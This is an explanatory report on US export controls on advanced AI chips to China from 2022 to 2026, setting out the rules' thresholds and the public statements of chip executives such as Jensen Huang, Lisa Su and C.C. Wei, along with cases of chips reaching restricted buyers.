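# What chip industry leaders have said about US export controls, 2022–2026

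## What do the US rules restrict, and which companies do they touch?

Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales to China of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. These limits are export controls, which are government rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. It has revised them every year since, under two presidents, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. Six current and former chief executives have commented on the controls as they changed: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, C.C. Wei of TSMC, Peter Wennink and his successor Christophe Fouquet of ASML, and Gary Dickerson of Applied Materials.

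### From design to working chip

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or AMD's MI300 series, is a chip for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia and AMD design these chips but own no factories, so they send the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes other firms' chips).

TSMC builds the circuits on discs of silicon, one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine prints a pattern with light. Other machines lay down thin films, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed and polish the surface flat. The Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography machines. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which no other company makes, print the finest patterns, and its immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the next finest. Applied Materials, in California, supplies many of the machines for the other steps. The processor then goes into a package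 beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. Only a few companies can make these chips, and the memory is also scarce, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

TSMC and ASML are foreign companies, but US export law covers much of what they sell. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, the law can apply to an item made abroad if US technology, software or equipment helped produce it. These rules have a wide reach because advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools.

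Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it since, except for a break in November 2026. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November, with the finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. It reinstated him on 23 November, while independent directors continued to investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Su became AMD's chief executive in October 2014. Wei became TSMC's chief executive in June 2018 and also became chairman in June 2024. Wennink led ASML from July 2013 until April 2024, when Fouquet succeeded him. Dickerson became chief executive of Applied Materials in September 2013.

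### October 2022: the first thresholds

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023).

Under the rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of calculating speed. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then its standard data-centre accelerator, met both conditions.

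Under the rule, equipment needed a licence if it was going to a Chinese plant producing logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer with non-planar transistors, NAND flash memory of 128 layers or more, or working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or finer. US citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed a licence to support production at such a plant, even if the goods involved had no American content. The rule could therefore apply to an American engineer servicing a foreign machine in a Chinese factory.

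### October 2023: performance density

Under the two-part chip test, Nvidia could avoid needing a licence by slowing a chip's links and leaving its calculating speed unchanged. It produced China-specific chips, accelerators weakened to fit the rules at the time, in this way. The A800 was an A100 with its link cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with the same cut.

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed from the test and put two numbers in its place. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is the old speed score under a new name:

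TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The second is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It is meant to stop buyers from getting round the TPP limit by using a larger number of small, efficient chips.

A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower band covered weaker data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

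Nvidia's next China-specific chip, the H20, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8). The chip measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is roughly 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814). Its TPP is 32 below the lower band's 2,400 threshold. It exceeds the band's other TPP threshold, 1,600, but that threshold covers only chips with a density of at least 3.2.

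| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

Because the test no longer included link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 a full-speed link of 900 gigabytes per second. It could also give the chip fast memory, since neither total processing performance (TPP) nor performance density measures memory.

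The October 2023 package also extended US licensing to some older immersion DUV machines that the Dutch government's own controls did not yet cover. From 17 November 2023, it required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company, wherever it operated, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5").

BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules together were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

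### Memory, machines and the AI diffusion rule

A BIS rule of 2 December 2024 targeted the parts of the supply chain that China would need to build its own accelerators. It placed high-bandwidth memory under control. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule added eight entries to the US control list and revised eight more, covering that memory, chipmaking equipment and related software. For DRAM, it replaced the 18-nanometre threshold with physical measures such as a memory cell area of less than 0.0019 square micrometres (Holland & Knight, 2024).

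Two new foreign direct product rules extended US jurisdiction over equipment from foreign factories, though the broader one exempted the Netherlands and Japan. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, whose members may receive US-controlled technology only under licence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, summarised the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The second aim is broader than the stated purpose of the 2022 and 2023 controls, which tied chip manufacture to military advantage.

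The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days. The AI diffusion rule, published on 15 January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained barred from buying them. Nearly all other countries were in a middle tier, with each country capped at a combined TPP of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

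The other January rule covers foundries and remains in force. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry such as TSMC to presume that any logic chip at the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can overcome this presumption if, for example, the designer is on an approved list or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

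### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the government closed the gap in the 2023 formula by letter, without publishing a new rule. On 9 April it told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed, needed a licence for export to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A week later AMD disclosed the same requirement for its own China-specific chip, the MI308.

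The policy changed in July 2025, when Nvidia and AMD said the government had assured them it would grant licences. On 11 August President Trump confirmed that, in return, the companies would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the two chips in China. BIS wrote no regulation to define this arrangement with the two companies.

In September 2025, BIS widened the Entity List to cover affiliates of listed organisations, mainly companies in which those organisations own at least half. It suspended that rule in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

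On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, and AMD the MI325X, in exchange for 25% to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement but changed how officials judge applications. Officials had previously presumed denial, but they now decide case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 (TPP 15,832, bandwidth 4,800) is well within these limits, and the MI325X (about 20,900 and 6,000) is just within them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell line is far outside them, with a TPP of about 36,000 for the B200.

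The conditions are heavy:

- The exporter must certify that US customers will see no delay to their orders, a condition close in spirit to the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers first call on advanced chips.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped of it to US customers.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples from every shipment, on US soil.
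- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The testing condition also helps explain how the government can collect its 25%. The relaxed review applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan has to enter the country first. A US tariff on chips covered by the same performance thresholds came alongside the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Trump called the payment a tariff.

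By 2026, the government's stated purpose had shifted. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, said that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). According to the rule, the conditions on these sales should also keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States, which is a much looser goal than denying China the chips.

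The January rule looks odd in giving case-by-case review to a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai while keeping a presumption of denial for its subsidiary in Malaysia. Some exporters doubted whether the subsidiary needed a licence at all, because the AI diffusion rule had absorbed the 2023 requirement on Chinese-parented firms and BIS had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. Data centres acting in good faith could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

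### November 2026: remote access

Chinese companies could still rent chips they could not buy. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and that it reaffirmed this in 2014. An interim final rule, published and in force on 19 November 2026, limits such rentals. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

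Under the main change in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which is about 758 H100s. Sites that share work as a single network count together. BIS will review applications case by case.

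The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. A data centre that already served them above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products and posts for users of online shops and social media, because it considers them a lesser threat.

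The rule makes three other changes. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that they will be diverted to buyers or countries not allowed to have them. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Foundries and packaging companies lose some of the ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent, is in a country where chip exports require a licence. Finally, BIS formally removed most of the AI diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so US controls can still apply to chips made by TSMC.

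BIS said the rule is meant to stop companies from "countries of concern" training advanced models on US chips for uses including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" throughout, under an executive order.) It is less clear how the government will treat older rental deals. The law firm Wiley Rein thinks the earlier law allowed them, while Morrison Foerster, another firm, notes that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

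## Why does Nvidia's Jensen Huang say that limits on China sales backfire, and does the record bear him out?

Jensen Huang argues that the limits hurt the United States. He says China will build AI with or without Nvidia, and that Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips will turn to Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the rival 910C accelerator. He is right that China has built strong AI models under the controls. It is much less clear that more Nvidia sales would have held Huawei back, because the Chinese government has also been keeping Nvidia's chips out.

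### From compliance to attack

For the first two years, Nvidia mostly adapted by releasing new China-specific chips after each rule. In January 2025 it attacked the AI diffusion rule, which set export caps by country.

Huang's bluntest criticism came in May 2025, a month after the Trump administration's letter had stopped H20 sales. "Export control was a failure," he told reporters at Computex, a trade show in Taipei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He said the H20 write-off was as big as many semiconductor companies. He still praised the administration for ending the AI diffusion rule, calling the move "a great reversal of a wrong policy".

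Huang made the economic argument on Nvidia's earnings call of 28 May 2025, saying that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to US industry". AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes him as adding that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". TechSpot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang applauds US trade moves* reports that Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of sales that quarter in China, once its largest chip market.

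In July 2025 the government promised to license the H20 again. In a CNN interview that month, Huang talked more about programmers than revenue. He wanted the "American tech stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them, to be the global standard. He said this required American companies to reach all the world's AI developers, half of whom were in China. The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears* also reports that he dismissed the worry that China's military would use Nvidia's chips.

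By autumn 2025, Beijing was the obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China. According to notes published by investingLive on 31 October (*Nvidia CEO Huang*, 2025), Huang said China had blocked the H20 and claimed to have plenty of chips, which he took as a sign that it did not want American ones. He still hoped to sell Blackwell there and called the Chinese market irreplaceable. He also said that day that Nvidia's presence in China was "really good for America and it's really good for China" (Fortune, 2025).

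On 3 December 2025, Huang met Trump, who was considering whether to allow H200 sales, and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that "we support export control", as long as American companies get "the best and the most and first", according to Fortune (2025). The National (2025) reported that in the Senate he pressed lawmakers to remove a provision that would have made it harder to sell chips to China. Around that time, lawmakers took the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill, which Bloomberg described as favourable to Nvidia, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Boss to China*. The act would have written into law much the same promise Huang was making, that American buyers come first. Without it, the promise stayed voluntary until the H200 rule of January 2026.

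When reporters asked Huang that day whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the H200, he said he was unsure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). Trump approved the sales five days later. In 2026, after a trip to Beijing with the president and the first H200 licences for selected Chinese customers, Huang said that China had "all the chips they need". Nvidia's forecast at that point assumed no revenue from China, as Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* reported. In June he told shareholders that Nvidia would put national security ahead of sales, according to Stan's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026).

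### Before Congress, December 2026

Huang gave two House committees a closed-door interview on 1 December 2026, a week after his return as chief executive. In his prepared remarks, he again argued that limits on American suppliers could backfire by leaving Huawei with a protected home market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. He wrote that the United States must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", a line quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He accepted that national security required some boundaries on chip sales, but wrote that within them America is stronger when its companies "compete — and win".

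Those boundaries may be wide. When the committees questioned Huang under oath, he answered that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). That wording is the release's one-line summary of the exchange, from a list of answers the two chairmen chose to support a charge of "willful blindness". It is a hostile paraphrase, but it agrees with what he had said about Blackwell in October 2025.

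Two days after the interview he testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee. His written text, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, gives three principles:

- The world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology.
- America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.
- Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, are important to America's freedom to innovate.

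In the Senate statement, Huang noted "earnest policy debates" about selling to China and promised full compliance whatever their outcome. He made no explicit case for selling there and mentioned neither Huawei nor 5G. He also wrote that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. This is very different from "export control was a failure", but he seems to have changed his tone more than his mind, since the two statements were only two days apart.

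### What his figures rest on

| Figure | Where it comes from | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to 50% | Huang, May 2025 | His word alone |
| China's AI market is worth $50 billion | Huang, 28 May 2025 | His estimate |
| Half of the world's AI developers are in China | Huang, July 2025 | His word alone |
| The H20 restriction led to a $4.5 billion charge | Nvidia, quarter to April 2025 | Company accounts |
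| The restriction would cost about $8 billion in sales in the next quarter | Nvidia, May 2025 | Company forecast |
| H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue | Nvidia, quarter to July 2026 | Company results |
| H200-related charges came to $0.4 billion | Nvidia, first half of fiscal 2027 | Company accounts |

Nvidia's accounts are solid evidence that the controls cost the company a lot of money, but not that they made the United States lose its lead. Huang's market-share figure is more relevant to the US lead because it suggests that Chinese buyers moved to other suppliers, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing what he counted as the market.

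His strategic argument has four steps, and each depends on the one before.

### Step one: China will have AI anyway

Chinese developers have continued to build AI models under the controls. In July 2026, Huang said "these Chinese models are excellent" and that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). At the time, Trump officials and American AI companies were alarmed about Kimi, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI.

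Kimi is questionable evidence for Huang's argument, though. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had likely trained its models on Nvidia chips. He also accused it of "distilling" Anthropic's technology, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios reported both claims in *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). If Kratsios is right, Kimi is little evidence of what China can do without American hardware.

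It also seems unlikely that China has all the chips it needs. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argued for keeping the export controls in his June 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. He said that computing power would probably decide the AI competition, and that China's best chips were much less capable than America's and were falling further behind, in significant part because of the controls. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in December 2025 that the controls had forced China into "increasingly desperate illicit procurement", a risk that buyers with enough chips do not usually take.

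Feith and Moolenaar both want strict controls, and neither offers a neutral measurement. But a July opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025), which did not object to Huang's business aims, came to a similar view, that the restrictions had slowed China's AI without stopping it. That seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. On that reading, the first step of Huang's argument is true but does little to undermine the controls, whose defenders mostly want China to have less computing power and to get it later.

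### Step two: lost sales pay for Huawei

The second step in the argument is that a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead. Huawei spends the revenue on designing its next chip, and its engineers learn from a large customer's complaints, so the next chip is better. On this view, US export controls protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition, much as a Chinese tariff would.

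The mechanism works at full strength only if Huawei can fill the orders, and Moolenaar doubted that it could. In an account published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, he said that China would have to rely on its own factories for the 910C, and that it was "far from clear" they could make the chip at scale, "or even at all". If the factories are the bottleneck, extra demand lengthens Huawei's waiting list and raises its prices, which gives it money to invest but not many more chips in the near term. How quickly the bottleneck eases depends mostly on access to chipmaking machines, which fall under separate controls.

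Beijing's conduct is a bigger problem for Huang's argument. If American limits protected Huawei, lifting them should have exposed it to competition. The United States eased them, first for the H20 and then for the H200, but the Chinese government intervened both times. Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2026 that China had "restricted" H200 sales, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia could not sell all the chips its US licences covered, and H200 shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. In November, the company said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

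The 25% tariff and the licence conditions explain some of that low figure. Huang could also reply that Beijing's refusal of the H200 in 2026 does not show how it would have behaved if the controls had never existed. The chip reached the market after three years of controls, when Beijing had good reason to think Washington might cut off supply again.

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, defends something close to Huang's position in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He accepts that the Chinese government wants its own chips regardless of US controls and is discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's. But he argues that the companies' interests differ from the government's, and that many would prefer the better foreign chip if left alone. In his view, American controls remove that choice and push them toward the suppliers Beijing favours.

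This is the best version of the argument, but it is difficult to test. Mueller cites a $47 billion Chinese chip fund that began in May 2024, nineteen months after the first US rule. The fund could have been a reaction to the controls, but Mueller also describes it as the latest step in China's pursuit of self-sufficiency, so China might have created a similar fund anyway. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips. The second step of the argument depends on how much faster Huawei improved as a result, which nobody has shown.

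### Step three: developers leave Nvidia's software

Most AI developers who use Nvidia's chips write for CUDA, its programming platform. Moving that code to another company's chips takes work, so each developer who learns CUDA is a likely future customer. Huang fears that developers will become tied to Huawei's chips in the same way. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that if DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, released a model on Huawei's chips first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" (*dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript*, 2026).

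Patel objected that a model like DeepSeek's can run on any accelerator. Huang replied that its developers might optimise it for Huawei's architecture, which would put the United States at a disadvantage. He may well be right about the engineering, since small gains in efficiency matter a lot when a company runs a model for millions of users.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, by thezvi, lists several places where Huang tries to have things both ways. In one, he wants to say both that Nvidia's sales would make no difference to how much computing power China has and that they would decide whether Chinese developers stay on CUDA. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a few thousand chips would not keep a country's developers loyal to a platform, and enough chips to do so would add substantially to China's computing power, which the controls exist to prevent. Huang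 could argue that the trade is worth making, but he would then have to give up the claim that the sales make no difference to China's computing power.

Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to a drug dealer's, saying Nvidia wants to "hook" China and gain power over it. Chinese officials can follow the same reasoning, which gives them a motive to keep purchases low. The H200 trade made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, too little to have made China dependent.

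### Step four: American influence shrinks

In the last step of Huang's argument, Huawei uses the scale it has built at home to sell abroad, and other countries build their AI on Chinese chips and standards. He compares this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became one of the world's largest equipment suppliers.

The comparison with 5G is loose, because the United States had no large maker of mobile network equipment left when 5G arrived, and export controls had not caused that. In AI chips it has the strongest companies in the world, and Huawei would need spare production before it could challenge them abroad. The danger Huang describes is a reasonable worry over ten years, but it had not shown up in Nvidia's results by late 2026, when the company was growing very fast with almost no Chinese revenue.

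Huang and his critics also disagree about what winning means. When Patel raised the prospect of a strong Chinese model that runs best on American technology, Huang said he saw it as good news because, in his view, the country that supplies the hardware has the influence. Most of his critics see that model as the problem because they care about what China can do with it, even if it runs on American chips.

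### Amodei and Congress

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shares Huang's view that China will keep trying to build a chip industry, but he opposes selling it American chips. He wrote in January 2026 that China was determined to build the industry "one way or another" and would need many years to do it. American sales cannot change that decision, he argued, so their main effect is to give China "a big boost during that time". He repeated his recommendation in a policy statement on 27 July 2026: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China."

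Amodei's argument needs checking as carefully as Huang's, since both have commercial interests at stake. Huang's company earns revenue from chip sales. Amodei's company, Anthropic, is an Nvidia customer, but it also competes with Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which would be weaker with fewer chips. Mueller says AI companies like Anthropic support the controls to protect themselves from competition. On the evidence so far, Amodei's account fits Beijing's behaviour better. China turned away chips it could have bought legally, as one would expect from a government set on self-sufficiency whatever Washington does. Amodei's argument is weaker on how much permitted sales would boost China's computing power, because they will not add much if Beijing keeps limiting purchases.

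Objections in Congress are mainly military. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, warned in a letter before the H200 decision that the sales would "turbocharge China's military". Moolenaar (2025) objected to their scale, writing to the commerce secretary that the decision could give China "potentially millions of chips" that were generations ahead of its own, and asking to see the analysis behind it. The shipments turned out to be small, though Moolenaar could not have known that when he wrote.

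Huang's troubles in November 2026 hardened these views. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing on 3 December by saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Warren accusing Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk. The next day Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, urged Congress to pass export control legislation by the end of the year.

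## What have AMD's Lisa Su and TSMC's C.C. Wei said, and how do chip makers answer for chips that reached China?

Lisa Su and C.C. Wei have been far more guarded about the controls than Huang. Su accepts limits on security grounds and wants American chips to sell as widely as possible within them. Wei has mostly promised that TSMC will comply. Nvidia, AMD and TSMC have all had to answer reports that their technology reached Chinese buyers the rules were meant to keep out, and Huang's answers to those reports have changed the most.

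### Su: security limits and wide access

In May 2025 AMD told investors that the new licence requirement for its MI308 would cost it about $1.5 billion in revenue that year. The requirement also led to about $800 million in inventory and related charges, according to The Economic Times (2026).

Su testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May, two days after AMD gave that estimate. She accepted that national security required export controls, but argued that countries unable to get American chips would adopt someone else's, even if those were worse at first. She favoured replacing the AI diffusion rule, which the administration was about to drop, with something simpler that would keep allied countries supplied.

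Su's argument resembles the last step of Huang's, that American influence shrinks as other suppliers spread, but she did not call the controls a failure. Her version is also easier to defend, because the diffusion rule capped sales to many countries that wanted American chips, whereas China's government has been discouraging companies from buying them.

AMD billed customers in China and Hong Kong about $7.75 billion in fiscal 2025, or 22.4% of its revenue, The Economic Times reports. Most of that must have come from products other than accelerators, because AMD could not sell its MI308 accelerator there for much of the year. Su may therefore have more to fear from a general breakdown in trade than from any single accelerator rule, which would help explain her milder tone.

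AMD sold some MI308s in China after the US government began granting licences under the 15% arrangement. On its February 2026 earnings call, the company reported about $390 million in these sales for the previous quarter and expected about $100 million in the next. Su said she was not forecasting any revenue from China beyond that because the situation was changing quickly. AMD had already applied for licences to sell the more powerful MI325X.

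On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The records cover H200s and MI325Xs from December 2025 to May 2026. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

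Caixin's *AMD遭做空股价跌近8% 美众议院披露其对华芯片出口数据* (2026) reports that AMD asked to sell 600,000 chips and received approval for 300,000, none of which had shipped. Subtracting AMD's figures from the totals leaves Nvidia with about 580,000 approvals out of 2.8 million requested, or about a fifth, compared with half for AMD.

AMD's licences covered 75,000 chips for each of four buyers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists them as DiDi, Kuaishou, a ByteDance subsidiary and a Tencent subsidiary. The Pentagon lists Tencent among companies it accuses of having military backing, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

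The word "unshipped" may be out of date. BIS's tables mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", but the tables date from 11 May, six months before Mast published them, and Caixin may have relied on them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but had been "very few", according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), which relays Reuters. He did not distinguish AMD's chips from Nvidia's in that remark.

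AMD has grown quickly without those sales. On the earnings call of 3 November 2026, Su reported that data-centre revenue had risen 97% in a year to a record $8.5 billion (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the company is putting more effort in China into AI PCs, local developer communities and university partnerships. This is a cheaper way to pursue the developers Huang worries about losing, and it depends less on licences for large accelerators.

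### Wei: compliance, and a separate matter of tariffs

Wei has less reason than Su to campaign against export controls, because TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and many of their competitors. If one customer loses its Chinese orders, TSMC can give that customer's factory time to another, as long as demand exceeds what TSMC can produce.

Wei's comments on export controls have accordingly been practical. On TSMC's earnings call of 16 January 2025, just after BIS announced its rule for foundries, he said the rule's effect looked manageable. TSMC was applying for permission to keep supplying the affected customers. He expected officials to grant it for non-AI chips, such as those used in cars, industrial equipment or cryptocurrency mining.

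Wei has treated tariffs separately from export controls. At TSMC's annual shareholders' meeting in June 2025, he said tariffs affected the company only indirectly, since importers pay them. They could still hurt TSMC if higher prices reduced demand, but he said demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

TSMC's American expansion also relates more to tariffs than to export controls, if it relates to either. At the White House on 3 March 2025, Wei announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States for three more chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, bringing the planned total to $165 billion. Trump presented the investment as a way for TSMC to avoid tariffs. Three days later in Taipei, Wei attributed it to demand from American customers. New factories in Arizona do not change which Chinese companies TSMC may supply, so the investment is weak evidence of his view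 of export controls.

### Three cases of diversion or alleged diversion

Wei promised compliance after TSMC had made chips that ended up with Huawei. Nvidia faces questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres. AMD's case concerns software it wrote for servers, and the evidence in that case is much weaker.

| | TSMC and Huawei | Nvidia and Megaspeed | AMD and IEIT Systems |
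|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Huawei's 910B accelerator contained a die made by TSMC | Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China; Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 | IEIT, a Chinese server maker, has been on the Entity List since March 2025 |
| Alleged | The chip designer Sophgo ordered the dies and they went to Huawei | Megaspeed or its affiliates diverted chips to China | IEIT kept receiving new AMD firmware after its listing |
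| Denied | Sophgo denies dealing with Huawei; TSMC denies supplying Huawei after September 2020 | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing; Huang says he did not believe it was diverting chips | AMD says the allegations misrepresent its business and that it obeys export law |

### How TSMC's silicon reached Huawei

Since 2020, US rules have barred foundries that use American technology from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei 910B and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US government.

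The die matched a design TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese company affiliated with the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips used in AI, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List.

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million chips matching the Sophgo design and that most had probably gone to Huawei. Reuters reported his estimate in April 2025, and its sources said the US investigation could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more for TSMC. A fine that large is plausible because the law allows up to twice the value of the transactions.

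TSMC says it did not know. This is a strong defence in a criminal case but a weaker one in a civil case, since BIS can fine a company that broke the rules unknowingly. A foundry also sees more than most sellers do, because it has the customer's design. The presumption in the January 2025 foundry rule builds on that access.

The case also complicates Huang's argument that American limits gave Huawei the customers it needed to improve. If Heim is roughly right, Huawei also got much of its supply from TSMC, through a gap in enforcement. Huawei's progress would then be weaker evidence that the controls backfire, because it would partly reflect chips that got past them.

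### What Huang said about smuggling, before and after

In Taipei in May 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that Nvidia's systems were too big to smuggle easily, since a full Blackwell rack weighed almost two tons. But many Nvidia chips ship in much smaller servers, and a smuggler does not have to hide a rack if the paperwork names an acceptable buyer.

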